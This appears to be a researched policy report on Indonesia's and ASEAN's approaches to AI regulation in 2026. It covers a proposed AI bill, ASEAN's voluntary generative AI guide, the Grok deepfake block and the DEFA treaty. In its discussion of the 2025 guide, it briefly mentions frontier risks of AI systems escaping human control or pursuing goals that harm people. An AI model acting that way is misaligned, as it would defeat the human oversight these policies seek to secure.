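Parliament began a separate effort that month. On 17 November its Commission I, which oversees communications and defence, proposed an AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme. The commission's deputy chair, Dave Laksono, called a dedicated law urgent and said Indonesia was falling behind countries such as Malaysia and Singapore (Putra, 2026, *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*). Singapore is a weak example, since its best-known AI framework is voluntary. Vietnam, which has a binding AI law, would have been a better one.

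Bob Hasan, who chairs parliament's legislation body, said the bill could go on the short-term list if it had an academic draft, the background study that accompanies an Indonesian bill. Otherwise it would have to wait on the medium-term list. The legislation body approved 62 priority bills on 25 November, Asmaaysi reported in *Prolegnas Prioritas 2027* (2026), and the full parliament approved an expanded list of 64 on 8 December. The expanded list includes an AI bill, according to Liputan6's *64 RUU Masuk Prolegnas Prioritas 2027, dari AI sampai Pemilu* (2026). The two late additions concern human trafficking and disability, Faisol reported in *DPR Setuju 64 RUU Masuk Dalam Prolegnas Prioritas 2027, Siap Dibahas* (2026), so the AI bill was probably already on the November list. Parliament can take up a listed bill but may not pass it. Commission I was also still working on cybersecurity and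 broadcasting bills.

The case for a statute is partly about democratic authority. The Jakarta Post editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) argues that executive orders and decrees alone are "fundamentally insufficient for a technology this consequential". A presidential regulation ranks below a statute, and a later president can replace it without parliament's approval. It also cannot create criminal penalties, which Indonesia's 2011 law on lawmaking reserves for statutes and regional regulations. If legislators want prison terms for the worst uses of AI, or new rights that override older statutes, they need to pass a law.

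Hafid argues for AI-specific regulation on grounds of accountability. She pointed to the government's blocking in 2025 of World App, a service that paid people for scans of their eyes. That case shows a real danger, but it also shows that the government could act without an AI law, as it did again when it blocked the chatbot Grok in 2026. However, blocking can remove a service from the country, but it can't get the street vendor's loan application reviewed again.

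Officials who favour lighter rules emphasise growth. Edwin Hidayat Abdullah, Komdigi's director general for the digital ecosystem, said of the planned presidential rules: "This is not about compliance, it is an enabler." He cited a study which found that about 80 per cent of Indonesians had used AI, but that it contributed only around 13 per cent to improving productivity. These figures may justify spending on skills and infrastructure, but they don't show that binding duties would hold productivity back. Hafid gave a more practical reason for restraint, saying her ministry was in no position to regulate every sector itself.

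In January 2024, Assegaf Hamzah & Partners defended soft law as appropriate "for now" because it guided developers without curbing a young industry. The firm expected customers' experience to show when Indonesia needed stricter rules. That position was reasonable for a temporary measure, but it has become harder to defend as the general regulation has been delayed, because the circular is still the main national text on AI ethics and the ministry has said it cannot really enforce the circular.

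## What has ASEAN added on generative AI, and what has Indonesia sought?

ASEAN published a voluntary supplement on generative AI in January 2025. In November 2026, its members signed a binding digital economy agreement that covers AI, though the AI provisions appear to be mostly about cooperation. Indonesia has called for a common regional framework on AI but is not known to have asked for binding rules.

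### From six risks to a working group

The 2024 guide named six risks of generative AI but left ASEAN to deal with them in a later adaptation:

- **Mistakes and anthropomorphism.** A system can give wrong medical advice or write insecure code so fluently that people trust it, or treat it as if it were a person.
- **Inaccurate answers and disinformation.** False claims can spread further and weaken trust in reliable sources.
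- **Deepfakes, impersonation and fraud.** Realistic fake images, voices and emails make identity theft and deception easier.
- **Infringement of intellectual property.** Developers may train on copyrighted work without a legal basis, or the output may resemble an existing work too closely.
- **Loss of privacy and confidentiality.** A model can reproduce personal data from its training material, and employees may type company secrets into it.
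- **Embedded bias.** A model can repeat stereotypes it learned from its data.

Senior digital officials and telecoms regulators set up the Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI), which the guide had proposed, at a retreat in Phnom Penh in March 2024. The digital ministers widened its mandate in January 2025. IMDA, which chairs the group, says it now leads and coordinates all of ASEAN's important AI initiatives. The group writes regional frameworks, develops assessments for particular industries, studies how AI affects people's livelihoods, and trains officials. It remains an advisory body under the senior officials' meeting.

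Indonesia presumably has a seat on the WG-AI, since the 2024 guide recommended including officials from every member state. But IMDA's account of the group doesn't mention Indonesia, and there is no known public record of who represents it or of any project it leads. IMDA gives more detail about companies' involvement. The group's fourth meeting, in Singapore in June 2025, took place alongside a Microsoft seminar on AI and the economy. The fifth, that September, was held alongside a course for policymakers organized with Google and a Singaporean school of public policy.

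### The 2025 generative AI guide

The WG-AI wrote the Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI (the 2025 generative AI guide), which ASEAN launched on 17 January 2025. It starts from the same six risks and adds two groups. Frontier risks concern very capable future systems, which might help someone build a biological weapon, escape human control, or pursue goals that harm people. Systemic risks come from widespread use of AI and include lost jobs and rising energy and water consumption.

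ASEAN lists both groups "for future consideration" and reports a broad consensus that the technology could not escape human constraints at the time. It also put AI-assisted cyberattacks in this category, but Komdigi was preparing to regulate them less than two years later.

Most of the guide consists of policy recommendations in nine areas.

| Policy area | What ASEAN could do |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Hold forums on how developers, cloud providers, deployers and users should share responsibility, perhaps leading to a voluntary framework |
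| Data | Compile open datasets in regional languages and develop a common approach to personal data |
| Trusted development and deployment | Write safety guidelines and agree on what developers should disclose to companies that use their models |
| Incident reporting | Agree on what counts as an AI incident and how organisations should track and report it |
| Testing and assurance | Develop benchmarks that reflect the region's languages and cultures, and list preferred testing tools |
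| Security | Share information about attacks and encourage schemes that reward outsiders for finding flaws |
| Content provenance | Share methods for showing where a piece of media came from, and collect real examples |
| Safety and alignment research | Bring together researchers and national AI safety institutes to share work and set priorities |
| AI for public good | Promote uses that benefit people, such as faster and cheaper public services |

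These nine headings match those of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, published in May 2024, and appear in the same order, so Singapore's influence is even easier to see in the supplement than in the 2024 guide. The contents differ somewhat. Singapore's framework discusses indemnities and insurance as ways to compensate people when something goes wrong, whereas ASEAN's accountability section stops at a common understanding of who is responsible. ASEAN thus left out the part closest to Fong's concern about legal recourse after harm.

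The guide's four detailed use cases cover a Vietnamese language model, a Thai one, a Singaporean testing toolkit and the consultancy Accenture's internal controls, but nothing Indonesian. Indonesia does appear in a shorter example about SEA-LION, a family of open-source models from the government programme AI Singapore. Its developers had tuned the latest version at the time to perform better in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, and were extending it to Javanese and Sundanese. Although SEA-LION is a Singaporean project, it is useful for Indonesian companies because, as ASEAN notes, leading Western models often serve the region's languages poorly.

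### What changed from 2024

The supplement differs from the 2024 guide mainly in its audience. The guide mostly advises companies, while the supplement is for policymakers and makes its recommendations to ASEAN as a whole. ASEAN explicitly left out recommendations to national policymakers, so a Komdigi official looking for advice on what Indonesia should do about deepfakes will find only proposals for regional cooperation.

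Companies should still use the definitions and practices in the 2024 guide, but the supplement adjusts the guide's seven principles for generative AI. Two of the adjustments lower expectations. ASEAN accepts that a company may not be able to find a model whose behaviour it can explain well. It also accepts that output will vary, and recommends setting measurable limits for acceptable results. Gojek's test for variation between model versions would be harder to apply to a chatbot that can answer the same question correctly in many different ways.

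The supplement, like the original guide, is voluntary. Most of its recommendations ask ASEAN to share practices, develop a "common understanding" or write further guidelines. It sets no deadlines and gives no one the power to enforce the recommendations. A voluntary approach is reasonable for methods of testing AI, which researchers were still developing. It is less convincing for incident reporting, because companies have an obvious reason not to publicise their failures and may need a legal duty to report them.

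### Deepfakes as a test: the Grok block

A year after the supplement came out, Indonesia faced one of the harms it describes. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available through the social network X. Around the start of 2026, people used it to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images without consent. On 10 January Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Hafid, the communications minister, called such deepfakes a serious violation of human rights, dignity and citizens' safety online, and her ministry summoned X to explain.

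The ministry used Ministerial Regulation No. 5 of 2020, which governs private operators of electronic systems. Operators must ensure that their services neither contain prohibited content nor help to spread it, and the ministry can block access to those that fail to do so. The regulation is older than both ASEAN guides and applies whether or not AI made the content. On 1 February, after X had set out in writing the steps it was taking to prevent misuse, the ministry conditionally restored access to Grok but kept the option of blocking it again.

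ASEAN addresses deepfakes mainly in its advice on content provenance. It recommends techniques such as digital watermarks, which hide a signal in an image, and cryptographic records of a file's origin and any edits to it. It acknowledges that people can remove or alter some of these markers, and that governments need to back these techniques with policies and enforcement. It limits its own role to sharing good practice, collecting examples and aligning with global standards.

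These tools would have done little for the people in Grok's images. A label can stop voters from believing a fake video of a candidate, but a fake nude image of a woman harms her even if every viewer knows it is fake. The supplement's advice on deployment is more relevant, because it recommends filters on user requests and system outputs, along with human moderation. ASEAN does mention non-consensual deepfake pornography, but as an example of a frontier risk.

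Komdigi's power to block Grok came from binding domestic law, and it would have had that power without the ASEAN guides. It is not known to have cited either one. It is harder to tell how much the block changed Grok, because Malaysia and the Philippines also blocked it that month and regulators elsewhere were putting pressure on X. Blocking is also crude, since it cuts off every user of a service, including those who have done nothing wrong.

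The episode also gives some support for regional cooperation. Three ASEAN members faced the same company over the same harm within about a week, and each acted under its own law. Shared definitions and reporting of incidents, which the supplement recommends, could have helped them compare evidence and agree on what X had to fix. But the three countries would still have needed national powers to make X respond.

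### A binding agreement with softer AI provisions

ASEAN's science ministers also issued a statement on AI in 2024, and ASEAN has a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025–2030. Like the guides, these are policy documents and create no legal duties for companies.

The Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) is different because it is a treaty. It covers subjects such as electronic payments, cross-border data flows, digital identity and cybersecurity, and it will replace ASEAN's 2019 agreement on electronic commerce. In Jakarta on 5 September 2023, while Indonesia chaired the bloc, ASEAN's leaders adopted a statement on developing DEFA (ASEAN, 2023). Thailand led the negotiations, which ASEAN declared substantially concluded in October 2025 and negotiators finished in May 2026.

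Ministers signed the agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026. Airlangga Hartarto, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, signed for his country, according to Ridwan's *Teken ASEAN DEFA di Manila, Pemerintah RI Bidik Ekonomi Digital* (2026; roughly, "Signing ASEAN's DEFA in Manila, Indonesia's government targets the digital economy"). The agreement was not yet in force in early December. Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date, but Singapore's trade ministry says the agreement will take effect 180 days after the signing, which would be 13 May 2027.

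Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, describes the treaty as legally binding, with common rules that extend to AI. The AI provisions, however, seem to commit governments only to talk to each other. ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023) placed AI under "Cooperation on Emerging Topics", which aimed to set up mechanisms for regulators to work together. JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, found that the provisions on emerging technologies provide for cooperation and the sharing of good practice but "lack binding obligations".

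JETRO wrote before the signing, so the final wording could be stronger. The text was still unpublished the day after the ceremony, according to the Taiwanese report *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (蕃新聞, 2026). An official ASEAN statement from that June (2026) lists AI among the areas the agreement covers but sets out no specific duties.

*Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, a policy brief from ERIA, a Jakarta-based economic research institute, had urged members to write AI-related commitments into DEFA. It argued that gaps in national AI strategies had fragmented regional policy, and that a treaty could bring members closer to global standards. But those gaps also make strict commitments hard to negotiate, because a government without an AI strategy is unlikely to accept detailed duties on AI.

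DEFA lets members that are ready start projects while others join later. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said this would keep ASEAN from moving at the pace of its slowest member. The first projects are likely to concern payments, business identities and trade documents. For now, an Indonesian company that uses AI to screen loan applicants has no known new duty under the agreement.

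In a joint statement, the digital ministers of ASEAN and Japan also called for safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications summarises the statement together with a work plan for 2026. The statement includes cooperation on developing legal and regulatory frameworks, the most explicit reference to law in ASEAN's recent AI documents. The ministry's fuller text lists both ASEAN guides as a basis for this work, along with a UN resolution and the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. It also refers to "country-specific" regulatory frameworks, which suggests that each member would still write its own laws. Apart from DEFA, ASEAN is not known to have adopted anything binding on AI in 2026.

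### What Indonesia asked for in 2026

Hafid gave the clearest statement of Indonesia's position at the Asia Economic Summit in Jakarta on 17 June 2026. She called on ASEAN countries to develop a common framework for governing AI so that it would not widen the gap between those with access to it and those without. She noted that deepfakes cross borders and that fraud now costs almost nothing to commit. She warned that global models that fail to learn local languages and values could erode ASEAN's identity.

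Hafid proposed that AI in the region should be "sovereign, interoperable, and trusted". Antara News' *Indonesia calls for joint ASEAN AI framework to bridge digital divide* (2026) explains that, under these principles, countries would control their own data, computing capacity and AI models. They would also support open standards, recognise one another's arrangements across borders, and share safeguards in line with ASEAN's existing AI principles.

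Sovereignty is the newest element because it concerns who owns and controls AI systems, not only how companies run them. It could conflict with interoperability. If Indonesia required companies to keep data and models under national control, a firm from Singapore or Vietnam might have to build separate systems to serve Indonesian customers. Hafid proposed open standards and mutual recognition to reconcile the two principles, but the report of her speech does not explain which would prevail in a conflict.

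The report also contains no request for binding rules. A common framework could be a treaty or another voluntary guide, but Hafid's reference to existing ASEAN principles fits a voluntary guide better. Much like ASEAN, she presented trust as a way to help companies adopt AI and to attract investment. She was speaking at an economic conference, not a meeting of ASEAN ministers, and Indonesia is not known to have proposed a draft text afterwards.

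Five months later, on 17 November, President Prabowo Subianto raised AI at the ASEAN–Japan summit in Manila. He told the other leaders that AI had made life easier and more efficient, but that it was equally important to ensure its safe use under "real and effective" human control. Putra (2026), in *Di KTT ASEAN-Jepang, Prabowo Tekankan AI Harus dalam Kendali Manusia* ("At the ASEAN–Japan summit, Prabowo stresses that AI must be under human control"), reports no proposal for a treaty, a regulator or a common legal standard. Most of Prabowo's other reported remarks were about digital trade and small businesses.

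Taken literally, Prabowo's standard is stricter than ASEAN's, since the 2024 guide allows a human out of the loop for low-risk systems. A rule requiring effective control would have to define it, for example as a named employee having the time, information and authority to reverse a decision. Prabowo did not define it, and the draft presidential regulations on AI were still awaiting his signature.

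Under ASEAN's consensus rule, any Indonesian proposal for a stronger framework would need Singapore's support. Singapore chairs the WG-AI and will also chair ASEAN in 2027. Hafid seemed to recognise this in June, when she said Indonesia was ready to work "with Singapore and all ASEAN partners".
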